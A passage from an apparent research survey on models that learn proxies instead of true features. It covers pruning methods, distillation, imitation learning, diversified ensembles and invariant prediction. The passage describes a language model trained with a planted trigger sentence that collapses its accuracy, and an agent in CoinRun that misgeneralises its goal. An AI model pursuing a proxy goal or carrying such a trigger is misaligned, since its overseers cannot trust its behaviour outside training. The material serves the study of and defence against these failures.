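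Yang, in *Negative Knowledge from Positive Evidence*, doubts that children can use indirect negative evidence at all. A learner would have to compare everything that two competing rules allow, which may take far too much computation or even be uncomputable. Ordinary speech also leaves out too many acceptable phrases. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat", and on one account children learn this from hearing "the cat that is asleep" instead. Yang checked this against about 180,000 utterances addressed to children. Eighteen adjectives appeared in such relative clauses but never before a noun, yet 12 of them, including "careful" and "annoying", are acceptable before a noun. The same test missed nine of the 12 adjectives in the data that behave like "asleep".

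Yang's own explanation is that children notice that "asleep" resembles words such as "here" and prepositional phrases, which don't go before nouns either. His figures cover only one class of adjectives and one version of the theory. But accidental gaps are at least as common in images, since a few hundred X-rays lack many combinations of features that could easily have occurred.

### The narrowest rule keeps the proxy

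Ordinary image classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn which label goes with an image but not how often each kind of image occurs, so a combination missing from the training data has no effect on them. A generative learner would model the absence of enlarged hearts in the PA view from the PadChest training data, but it would infer the wrong thing from it.

Suppose half of all possible images of enlarged hearts are AP. The rule "enlarged heart in the AP view" then covers half as many images as the rule "enlarged heart", so the 143 AP images in the training data favour the narrower rule by $2^{143}$ (about $10^{43}$) to 1. The ratio is this large only because the calculation assumes that the images are a random sample of all images of enlarged hearts, but Zhang and colleagues selected them by view.

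The narrowest rule for normal chests likewise requires both a normal heart and the PA view. An enlarged heart in the PA view fits neither rule, so a learner that follows the size principle should decline to answer. Declining is safer than a confident wrong diagnosis, and a hospital could pass such images to a radiologist. But all 53 link-breaking test images would go to the radiologist, and the learner would classify none of them by heart size.

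In the earlier example of cars with a patch, clean data help only with the cars. The narrowest rule for cars no longer includes the patch, but a horse with a patch still fits neither rule. To classify it, the learner must make the bolder assumption that a feature missing from the approved examples should not affect the answer.

### Pruning what the approved examples don't use

Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, turn this assumption into a method, explanation-guided exposure minimisation (EGEM). They have in mind a user who gets a trained model from someone else and has a small set of images on which its answers are right and its heatmaps look sensible. The original training data, with the proxy, are out of reach. EGEM looks for new parameters $\theta$ that minimise

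$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert R(x,\theta) - R(x,\theta_{\text{old}})\rVert^2 + \Omega_x(\theta)\right],$$

where $R$ is the explanation of the model's answer, such as a heatmap, and $\Omega$ measures the model's exposure, meaning its overall sensitivity to changes in the input. The first term preserves the reasoning that the user approved, and the second weakens everything else.

Minimising this directly is too hard for a deep network, so Linhardt and colleagues treat each connection separately. Let $a$ be the activation of a unit, $w$ the weight of its connection to a unit in the next layer, and $d$ a measure of how that next unit affects the output. In the simplest case, the connection contributes $awd$ to the explanation, and the objective becomes

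$$\mathbb{E}\left[(awd - aw_{\text{old}}d)^2 + \lambda(wd)^2\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2d^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2d^2] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[d^2]}\,w_{\text{old}}.$$

If $a$ and $d$ are independent, $d$ cancels, and the method simply multiplies each unit's output by

$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2] + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a unit whose mean square activation on the approved images is 4 keeps 80% of its output, and a unit with a mean square of 0.01 keeps about 1%.

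In the two-feature model with weights $(1, 2)$, clean examples are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$. With $\lambda = 1$, pruning halves the core feature's weight and reduces the proxy's weight to zero because the proxy is absent from these examples. The classifier then gets the misleading example $(1, -2)$ right. Fine-tuning on the same examples would leave the proxy's weight at 2, because an absent feature receives no gradient.

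If the approved examples contain the proxy, the same calculation shows that pruning makes the classifier depend more on the proxy relative to the core feature. On the original examples, $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$, the core feature has a mean square of 1 and keeps 50% of its weight, while the proxy has a mean square of 4 and keeps 80%. Pruning therefore can't remove proxies such as the X-ray view, which are present in some form in every image.

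### When one unit serves both features

A unit that responds to both the horse and the copyright tag would stay active on clean pictures of horses, so EGEM would keep it. PCA-EGEM deals with this by pruning directions instead of units. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most across the approved images. If $U_k$ is one of these directions and $\bar a$ is the average activation, the method computes

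$$h_k = U_k^\top(a - \bar a), \qquad c_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]}{\mathbb{E}[h_k^2] + \lambda},$$

multiplies each $h_k$ by $c_k$, and converts the result back into activations.

Suppose the approved pictures move two units together, to $(2, 2)$ or $(-2, -2)$, while the tag would move them in opposite directions. Each unit has a mean square of 4, so with $\lambda = 1$ EGEM would let 80% of the tag's effect through. In PCA space, the direction in which the units move together has a mean square of 8 and keeps 89%. The direction in which they move oppositely has a mean square of zero, so the tag's effect is removed. If the tag moved the units in the same direction as the horse does, neither method could separate the tag from the horse.

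### How well pruning works

Linhardt and colleagues tested the methods with 700 correctly classified clean images per class, repeating images for classes that had fewer. They then pasted the proxy onto every test image in every class.

| Task | Proxy in the original training data | Share of the affected class with it | Results with the proxy on every test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Three pixels in the corner of 8s | 70% | All methods removed most of the damage |
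| Skin lesions | Coloured patch beside common moles | 1.5% | PCA-EGEM gained over 10 points, plain retraining almost nothing |
| Carton or crate, carton or packet | Watermark and web address on cartons | 43.8% | PCA-EGEM did best |
| Carton or envelope | Watermark and web address on cartons | 43.8% | Plain retraining did best |
| Mountain bike or tandem | Grey frame around mountain bikes | 2.8% | No method improved on the original |

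The skin-lesion result matches the two-feature model's prediction. Retraining the whole network on clean images made it more accurate on clean images but barely changed its response to the patch. On the digits, retraining did weaken the proxy, perhaps because it altered weights that both features shared. But retraining needed more than 200 images per class to reach 90% accuracy with the proxy present, while the other methods needed only 25.

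The mountain-bike network had relied only slightly on the grey frame. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the ordinary accuracy it lost through pruning outweighed what it could gain by ignoring the frame.

In further tests on the digits, the proxy was a blur, a colour shift or the removal of the lower part of the digit. EGEM lowered accuracy in all three cases, while PCA-EGEM kept it high. The corner pixels had affected only a few units, which suits unit-by-unit pruning, but these three proxies affected many.

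PCA-EGEM also worked on a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive reviews in its training data. When every test review ended with that sentence, the model's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%, no better than guessing. After the model was pruned using 2,000 ordinary reviews, its accuracy was 88.8% with the sentence and 90.1% without it.

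In most of these tests, the researchers knew the proxy and used that knowledge to assemble the clean images. For skin lesions, they manually removed every picture with a patch. Someone who doesn't know the proxy would have to hope that it is missing from the approved examples. The original training data also included many examples of the affected classes without the proxy, so the networks must have learned something about the core feature too. If the proxy and the class were completely correlated, pruning the proxy might leave the network with little to classify by.

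An experiment on CelebA comes closer to the case of an unknown proxy. The researchers took a classifier for blond hair and chose 200 correctly classified portraits per class, using heatmaps to check that the classifier relied on the hair. They examined what had changed only after pruning. The original classifier had treated shirt and suit collars as evidence against blond hair, and this effect was much weaker after pruning. The pruned classifier found more of the blond people among men and among people with neckties or goatees, but fewer among people in hats and in blurry pictures, where the hair is hard to see and weaker clues had been useful.

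### Why clean examples can't set the pruning strength

The setting $\lambda$ determines how much the method removes. Stronger pruning tends to lower accuracy on clean images, because some useful features are rare there. Its benefit appears only on images where the proxy has the wrong label, so it can't be measured on clean data. A user who chose $\lambda$ for the highest clean accuracy would therefore often prune hardly at all.

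As a rule of thumb, Linhardt and colleagues apply the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on held-out clean images by no more than 5%, and they recommend a limit between 1% and 5%. The best limit varied between tasks, and nobody could have found it from the clean images. For cartons and envelopes, 5% was too high, which partly explains why retraining did better there.

The method can't distinguish a proxy from a genuine sign that is missing from the approved examples. If none of the approved X-rays show a rare sign of a disease, the unit for that sign is as inactive as the unit for a hospital tag, and pruning removes both. A larger and more varied set of examples usually protects more of the genuine signs, but each added image also increases the chance that the set includes the proxy.

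### Learning from a teacher trained on clean images

Clean examples can also guide the training of a new model. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) trains a "teacher" network on a small clean set, then a "student" on a larger set that contains the proxy. The student learns to match both the labels and the teacher's predicted probabilities, which is called distillation.

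The teacher's probabilities carry information that the labels lack. Suppose the core feature is 1 in one diseased image and 3 in another, while the proxy is 2 in both. A student can predict their shared label from the proxy alone. But a teacher that uses only the core feature gives the two images different scores, and the student must use the core feature to match them. If the core feature were equally strong in every diseased image, the teacher's scores would add no information beyond the labels.

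Boland and colleagues also attach small linear classifiers to the inner layers of both networks and train the student to match the teacher at those layers. They had found that a network that relies on a proxy becomes confident too early, and that this happened in the very first layers when the proxy was a noise pattern spread over the whole image. Matching the teacher layer by layer penalizes the student for this early confidence.

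They tested this on chest X-rays with and without a collapsed lung, and on malignant and benign skin lesions. The teacher had 20% of the images. An artificial proxy matched the label in all of the student's images but was equally common in both classes of the test images. The table shows how well each model ranks diseased images above the others, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Training method | Chest, noise | Chest, fixed square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square |
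|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no proxy in the data | 0.709 | 0.755 | 0.749 | 0.809 |
| Ordinary training | 0.489 | 0.533 | 0.521 | 0.600 |
| Distillation, final layer only | 0.606 | 0.640 | 0.632 | 0.667 |
| Distillation, inner layers too | 0.689 | 0.747 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| No teacher, penalty on confidence in inner layers | 0.635 | 0.677 | 0.753 | 0.731 |

With distillation in the inner layers, the student did nearly as well as a network trained without the proxy, and slightly better on skin images with noise. The last row shows that part of the gain doesn't require clean images, since just discouraging early confidence also helped a great deal. The paper's tables don't include the teacher's own scores, so it isn't clear how much training on the larger dataset improved the student over the teacher.

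Counterexamples also helped determine when training stopped. The validation images had the proxy equally often in both classes, and the researchers stopped training when the loss on those images no longer improved. In one experiment, on synthetic brain scans, the validation data had the same correlation as the training data. Distillation still reduced, but did not close, the gap in sensitivity between scans that followed the correlation and scans that broke it. The proxy was much weaker in that experiment, with a prevalence of 65%.

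Training the teacher on as few as 56 skin images substantially reduced bias. A teacher trained on chest X-rays from a different hospital also worked, but needed more images. When just 5% of the teacher's diseased chest images contained the noise or the fixed square, the student did noticeably worse. For a square whose position varied, even 15% did little harm, probably because that proxy is harder for a network to learn. Curators therefore most need to exclude the proxies that networks learn easily, and many of these, such as tags and medical devices, are also easy for people to see.

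### Imitating an expert

Imitation learning trains an agent on demonstrations that pair each situation with an expert's correct action, with no examples of mistakes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The second gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

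The light is an excellent proxy because braking lasts for a while. If a driver brakes for 50 video frames, the light is off only in the first, so a network that copies the light matches the driver in the other 49. On the road, the light comes on only after the network itself brakes, so a network that waits for the light never starts braking. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light.

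The first frame of each braking episode is a counterexample, but such frames are rare in the demonstrations and equally rare in a held-out set. De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of agents in simulated control tasks and Atari games. These agents predicted the expert's held-out actions almost perfectly but performed worse than agents without the extra input. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the prediction error and the score.

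Wang and colleagues found a similar result in a realistic driving game. Networks that saw the car's recent path predicted the held-out demonstrations better than networks that didn't, but averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4.

Their remedy begins by training one network to act on any subset of its inputs. For each training example, a random list $G$ of zeros and ones hides some of the inputs, and the network receives both the remaining inputs and the list:

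$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\; G),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists item by item. With $n$ inputs, this gives $2^n$ candidate policies in a single network. The demonstrations can't show which one is right, so the researchers look for new information in one of two ways:

- **Expert queries.** They let the agent act, find the situations in which the candidate policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there.
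- **Rewards.** They run different candidates, record the total reward of each run, and estimate by linear regression how much each input helps or hurts. They then try the promising subsets more often.

In two simple control tasks, both approaches identified the true causes of the expert's actions. With rewards, agents performed almost as well as agents without the proxy within tens of runs. The approach that queried the expert needed far fewer queries than DAgger, the standard method of asking an expert about situations the agent reaches. For similar results, DAgger needed hundreds of queries in one task and tens of thousands in the other.

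In the Atari games, expert queries didn't help, but rewards did. The researchers think that agreement with the expert imperfectly predicts an agent's score. An agent can agree with the expert in most situations and still lose by disagreeing in the few that decide the game.

The search also requires inputs that separate the causes from the proxies. For the games, another network first compressed each picture into 30 or 50 numbers. When the researchers deliberately mixed the inputs of one control task, performance fell, more so with expert queries than with rewards.

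Larger robot systems make the search harder. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a robot policy whose image representation has 153,600 numbers, too many to try every subset. The policy learns which inputs to use during training, and it did better than the same kind of policy without this step. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze, which indicates what people consider relevant and so adds information that the recorded actions lack.

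*BPP* (2026) reports that adding past observations still often makes robot imitators worse, and that most high-performing policies use only the current observation. It proposes giving the policy a few meaningful past frames instead of the whole history, which leaves fewer accidental patterns to learn.

*CUPID* (2025) corrects a set of demonstrations by removing some of them. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but horizontal pulls occurred more often against a white background. The method traced the robot's failures to those demonstrations and removed many of them, after which the robot succeeded in 84% of tests against a white background. The removed demonstrations all showed correct actions, and the method could tell there were too many of them only from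 the robot's failures.

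## Can unlabelled inputs from the new situation expose and settle the ambiguity?

The rules "enlarged heart" and "AP view" agree on every PadChest training image but disagree on a clinic's AP images of healthy people. A corrector can use that disagreement to find both rules before a radiologist has labelled the clinic's images, but the unlabelled images don't show which rule is right.

### Training two heads to disagree

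*Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Lee, Yao and Finn, turns this idea into a method called DivDis. It uses one network with several output layers, or heads, each of which gives its own answer. Every head learns to fit the labelled training data (the source data). On the unlabelled target inputs, the method trains the heads to give answers that are statistically independent of each other. For heads $f_i$ with answers $\hat y_i$, the loss is

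$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(\hat y_i; \hat y_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the source data. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads, which measures how much one head's answers on the target inputs reveal about another's:

$$I(\hat y_i; \hat y_j) = \sum_{u,v} p(u,v)\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}.$$

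It is zero if the answers are independent. The third term compares the mix of answers a head gives on the target inputs with an expected mix $p(y)$, such as the mix of labels in the source data. Without this term, a head could give the same answer to every target input, which would make its answers independent of every other head's.

The method aims for independence rather than disagreement between heads, because a head that reversed every answer of another head would disagree with it completely while using the same feature. The mutual information between the two would be as high as if one were an exact copy of the other.

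The two-feature model shows how the loss separates the features. Suppose the target inputs are equally divided among the two kinds of training example and the two kinds with the proxy reversed:

| Target input | Answer from the proxy | Answer from the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| $(a, b)$ | $+1$ | $+1$ |
| $(-a, -b)$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| $(a, -b)$ | $-1$ | $+1$ |
| $(-a, b)$ | $+1$ | $-1$ |

A linear head that fits the source data must give the answers in the first two rows. The inputs in the last two rows are opposites, so its answers there must be opposites too. This leaves only two possible sets of answers, shown in the table's two columns. If the proxy is larger, ordinary training leads both heads to the proxy's column, where their mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum. If one head switches to the other column, the heads agree on exactly half of the inputs, so one head's answer doesn't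 help predict the other's and their mutual information falls to zero.

The loss is lowest when each head follows a different feature, but it would be the same if the heads swapped features, so it doesn't identify the core feature. The last two rows are also essential, because if the clinic's X-rays had the same perfect link between features as the training data, the heads could become independent only by getting inputs like the training examples wrong.

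Lee and colleagues tested a similar task with points on a plane. The two heads learned nearly the same rule for about the first 100 training steps, and then each learned to use a different feature. One head still found the core feature when noise made it harder to learn.

### Choosing between the heads

To choose a head, DivDis ranks the target inputs by how much the heads disagree. A person labels the top few (16 by default), and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. When two heads disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so a single reliable label can be enough. One label was enough on the stacked images of digits and photographs, where the photograph was the core feature. With randomly chosen inputs, it took about 32 labels, because the heads agree on many inputs.

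Labelling such an input makes it a real counterexample to the rule that gets it wrong. DivDis therefore still needs a few counterexamples, but it uses them to choose between trained heads rather than to train one. Choosing takes far fewer labels. With four, DivDis outperformed two methods that trained on 128.

A person can also choose between the heads without target labels by comparing their heatmaps. On the stacked images, one head's heatmap highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the photograph. Someone who knows that the photograph matters can pick the right head by looking at the heatmaps for a single training image.

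### Results under complete correlation

The researchers tested DivDis on their completely correlated versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI and left the target data unchanged. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Guessing would score 50% on the image tasks and 33.3% on MultiNLI, where the model classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Proxy | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
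|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA | Slightly open mouth | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA | Attractiveness | Smile | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA | Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

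The comparison favours DivDis because the other two methods had no unlabelled target inputs. A fairer test applied the same selection step to two independently trained networks, and the better one reached only 36.0% on Waterbirds. Ordinary networks tend to learn the same proxy, leaving no good one to select, so most of the gain must come from training the heads to differ.

On wavy hair, DivDis did worse than ordinary training (ERM). ERM already scored 71.9% there, so the proxy was apparently less of a problem, and forcing the heads to differ may have hurt more than it helped.

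The gain was also small for a naturally occurring proxy, the chest drain used to treat a collapsed lung. The chance of ranking a patient with a collapsed lung but no drain above a person without the condition rose from 0.717 to 0.737. It hardly changed for patients with a drain. The researchers had selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which requires knowing that the drain is the proxy.

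The core feature is harder to find when there are several proxies. In one test, each image combined four pictures from different datasets, and all four predicted the label in training. With four heads, the best head for handwritten digits reached 99.4%, but the best one for photographs reached only 53.4%. A network trained to use the photographs could reach 68.7%. If the core feature is the hardest one to learn, DivDis may not produce a head that uses it, and labels for choosing among the heads wouldn't solve that.

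### D-BAT asks for contradiction

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method called D-BAT, which trains separate models one after another. The first model gets ordinary training. The second learns from the same labelled data, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the answer $+1$, the penalty is

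$$-\log\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big).$$

When the first model gives 0.99, the penalty on the second is about 3.9 for also giving 0.99 and 0.02 for giving 0.01. D-BAT therefore trains the second model to contradict the first on every unlabelled input, whereas DivDis trains its heads to be independent. On images that stacked a digit and a photograph, with the two completely correlated in the training data, the better D-BAT model scored 73.3%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary training. It scored 58.0% when the unlabelled photographs showed other things, such as frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that badly chosen unlabelled inputs can create a new shortcut. If these inputs are easy to tell apart from the training data, the second model can contradict the first on them without learning another useful feature.

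### The unlabelled data have to suit the method

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) shows that the difference between independence and contradiction matters a great deal. Its analysis depends on how often the proxy gives the right answer in the unlabelled data.

Suppose the unlabelled inputs in the two-feature model include only the two kinds on which the features disagree. A model that follows the core feature then contradicts the proxy on every input, so D-BAT rewards it. But DivDis penalises a core head and a proxy head as heavily as two identical heads, because either head's answers can be worked out from the other's. If all four kinds of input are equally common, the two heads are independent and DivDis doesn't penalise them. But D-BAT penalises the core model for agreeing with the proxy on the half of the inputs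 where both features give the same correct answer.

Experiments on the stacked images confirmed this. D-BAT did best when the digit always pointed to the wrong answer in the unlabelled data, and DivDis did best when the digit was right half the time. At other proportions, accuracy fell by as much as 30 points. When the digit was almost always right, both methods did no better than chance. Changing the strength of the penalty or training more models didn't recover the lost accuracy.

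Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the proportion and combining the two penalties accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable proportion. Both require measuring how often the proxy matches the correct answer on unlabelled inputs, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know what the proxy is.

The network matters as much as the unlabelled data. In a comparison of several architectures and pretraining methods on the completely correlated version of Waterbirds and on Office-Home, a dataset of pictures of everyday objects, the second-best choice was typically 10 to 20 points behind the best, and no choice was best on both datasets. Performance on ImageNet predicted these results poorly. The network that ranked third on ImageNet failed completely with DivDis on both datasets.

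Training more models did not raise D-BAT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which was 57.1% with two, three, four or five models when using the second-best network. Benoit and colleagues also prove that disagreement alone guarantees very little. For 100 unlabelled inputs, there are 199 sets of yes-or-no answers such that no two agree on more than half of the inputs and none is right on more than half. Finding a useful second rule therefore depends partly on the network's inductive bias, which must favour the core feature over the many other ways to disagree.

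The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. In one experiment, the training data had two proxies. A simple fully connected network tended to learn one, and a ResNet18 tended to learn the other. With one set of unlabelled images, D-BAT reached 89.2% with the simple network and 56.7% with the ResNet18. With another set and the same training data, it reached 55.4% and 77.0%, respectively. In all these tests, the researchers assumed that someone would pick the best available model, so the failures come from searching for rules, not from choosing between them.

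Some later methods rely less on a large set of unlabelled target inputs, but they don't solve this problem directly:

- *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) encourages models to disagree on difficult training examples instead, which makes the approach practical on ImageNet. Under complete correlation, however, the core feature and the proxy give the same answer even on difficult training examples, so disagreement there can't separate them.
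- *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs about 30% of the training images and trains the heads to agree on clear images and disagree on blurred ones. Its purpose is to detect unfamiliar inputs, and blurring an image doesn't reverse its proxy.
- *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) is designed for cases with very few unlabelled target inputs. It trains one classifier for the worst of many plausible target distributions, and improves on ERM by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 6.6 on Coloured MNIST. But it also uses labelled data from several sources, which can contain information that a single source lacks.

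### When an agent could be pursuing either of two goals

The same ambiguity occurs in agents that learn from rewards. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, always put the coin at the right-hand end during training. The agent was rewarded only for touching the coin, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level.

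When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues replicated the failure in their paper on goal misgeneralisation.

The agent didn't ignore the coin completely. Any agent running right will sometimes touch the coin by accident, so Langosco's team estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The trained agent missed it less often than that. Putting the coin in random places in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, but those levels provide counterexamples, which this problem assumes are unavailable.

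The coin had always stood next to a wall, so the agent could have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But its critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, and its estimates were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies from the same rewards.

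### Finding both goals without new rewards

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used unlabelled levels to separate the two goals. Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) works as follows:

1. The agent trains on ordinary levels and records which situations brought a reward and which didn't.
2. It explores 50 new levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right, and saves images from the first 50 time steps of each. It receives no rewards there.
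3. ACE compares these images with the earlier records and produces two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
4. A person looks at a typical high-scoring image for each function and picks the right one. Alternatively, the agent keeps both and maximises their average, which the researchers call the prudent version.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 time steps on the new levels, using its own estimate of the reward.

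They then tested the agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin just by running into it. Ordinary training added less than four points to that, while ACE added about ten without a human choice and about sixteen with one. In one level, both agents jumped over the coin, but the ACE agent went back for it while the ordinarily trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

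It is hard to tell how close ACE came to solving the problem. The best agent still failed to get the coin in 28% of levels. The paper doesn't include an agent trained with real rewards on the new levels, which would show how many of those failures are due to the game's difficulty. Unlike the ordinary agent, the ACE agents also had extra practice on levels of the new kind.

The results come from Aligned AI, the company that developed the algorithm and employs Armstrong, and from co-authors at other institutions. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain step 3 in enough detail for others to rebuild it. Shah and colleagues confirmed in a replication that ordinary agents learn the wrong goal, but they didn't test ACE.

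### A label, a preference or caution

ACE's new levels show that reaching the end and getting the coin are different goals, but not which one the designers wanted. This problem is clearer in another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where neither goal is obviously right. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake if the designers care about shape and correct if they care about colour, and no number of unrewarded mazes could show which they care about.

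Someone has to add that information, either by labelling a case where the rules disagree or by choosing between the rules. The person who picked one of ACE's two images was choosing between rules, and so is a radiologist who rejects a heatmap that highlights the wrong part of an X-ray. If nobody is available to choose, the system can still act cautiously.

A classifier can be cautious by declining to answer when the rules conflict. If one head gives an enlarged heart a probability of 0.99 and the other gives 0.01, their average of 0.5 reveals the conflict. Pagliardini and colleagues found that averaging D-BAT models reduced overconfidence on unfamiliar pictures. The highest probability in the average was usually below 0.7, while ordinary ensembles often gave more than 0.9. Accuracy on familiar pictures was slightly lower, at 91.2% instead of 92%.

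In the PadChest task, a head that used the heart and a head that used the view would disagree on all 53 images that break the link between the two. A learner with the narrowest rules would decline to classify the same images. With two heads, however, a radiologist's first few answers would show which head to trust, and that head could classify the rest.

An agent can often do better by satisfying both goals than by declining. The prudent version of ACE averages the rewards for the two goals, so if each is worth 1, it scores 1 for achieving both and 0.5 for achieving only one. It can achieve both by running to the right-hand end and then coming back for the coin. But when it can achieve only one, it has no reason to prefer the coin, which may partly explain why it got fewer coins than the agent whose goal a human chose.

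Caution also protects only against the rules the search has found. In CoinRun, a search could have returned "go right" and "reach the wall", the two proxies the agent and its critic had learned. A cautious agent could then have satisfied both goals without touching the coin.

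## How does evidence from several contexts remove a proxy, and what does it require?

A clinic's unlabelled X-rays can show that two rules differ, but not which one is right. Labelled X-rays from a second hospital can also show which one is right, as long as the link between view and diagnosis is stronger or weaker there than at the first. The link doesn't have to be reversed at the second hospital.

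### One rule for two contexts

Coloured MNIST's training data come from two contexts. The digit's shape agrees with the label equally often in both, but its colour agrees more often in one than in the other. The table gives each feature's reliability and the log-odds that the best classifier assigns to it.

| Feature | 80% context | 90% context | Pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% (1.10) | 75% (1.10) | 75% (1.10) |
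| Colour | 80% (1.39) | 90% (2.20) | 85% (1.73) |

The best weight on colour is 1.39 in the 80% context and 2.20 in the 90% context, so no single weight is best in both. For a classifier that uses only shape, a weight of 1.10 is best in both contexts. Colour is more reliable than shape in each context, and the only evidence against it is that its reliability changes.

Pooling the contexts destroys this evidence, because colour then appears to be right 85% of the time everywhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers routinely pool data this way. The handwritten digits behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and its makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. The shuffling discarded the information about what stays stable from writer to writer.

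Evidence from several contexts still depends on counterexamples. If a yes-or-no proxy agrees with the label at different rates in two contexts, at least one rate is below 100%, so that context contains examples where the proxy is wrong. Here, such examples make up 20% of one context and 10% of the other. The context labels add a reason to attribute these disagreements to colour instead of shape.

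A proxy measured as a number can be an exception. Suppose the answer $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the core feature equals $y$, and the proxy is $2y$ in one hospital and $3y$ in another. If a linear model gives the core feature weight $w_1$ and the proxy weight $w_2$, predicting the exact value of $y$ in both hospitals requires $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 + 3w_2 = 1$, so $w_2$ must be zero. But a classifier only has to get the sign right, which the proxy does in both hospitals, so ordinary classifier training would keep using it.

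### Testing which features are stable

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned stability into a statistical test. Their method, invariant causal prediction, looks for the direct causes of an answer among a list of measured features:

1. Take every possible set of features, including the empty set.
2. Test whether a regression on that set has the same coefficients and the same spread of errors in every context.
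3. Keep the sets that pass.
4. Report only the features that belong to all of the sets that passed.

If the test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% chance that every feature the method reports is a direct cause. This is because the set of direct causes is stable, so it passes the test at least 95% of the time, and when it passes, the method can't report any feature outside it. The guarantee requires that the differences between contexts don't directly affect the answer, but nobody has to know which features they do affect.

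The guarantee makes the method conservative. With only one context, every comparison passes and the method reports nothing. It also reports nothing on Coloured MNIST, even with unlimited data, because the two labels are equally common in both contexts, so the empty set passes. If one context had more high digits than the other, the label frequencies would differ, and with an ideal test the method would reject the empty set and report shape.

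Peters and colleagues prove that, in a linear model with Gaussian noise, some kinds of variation between contexts are enough to find all the causes. One is a separate context for each feature, in which something disturbs only that feature. Another is a single extra context in which the noise in all the features changes at once. Merging similar contexts gives each test more data, but it can only shrink the set of causes the method could identify.

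Testing every subset of features soon becomes impractical, since 20 features have more than a million subsets. It also makes little sense for images, where a single pixel is neither a cause nor a proxy.

### Penalising rules that suit only some contexts

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) lets a network learn the features. Write $\Phi$ for the part of the network that computes them, $w$ for the classifier on top, and $R^e$ for the average loss in context $e$. The ideal version is

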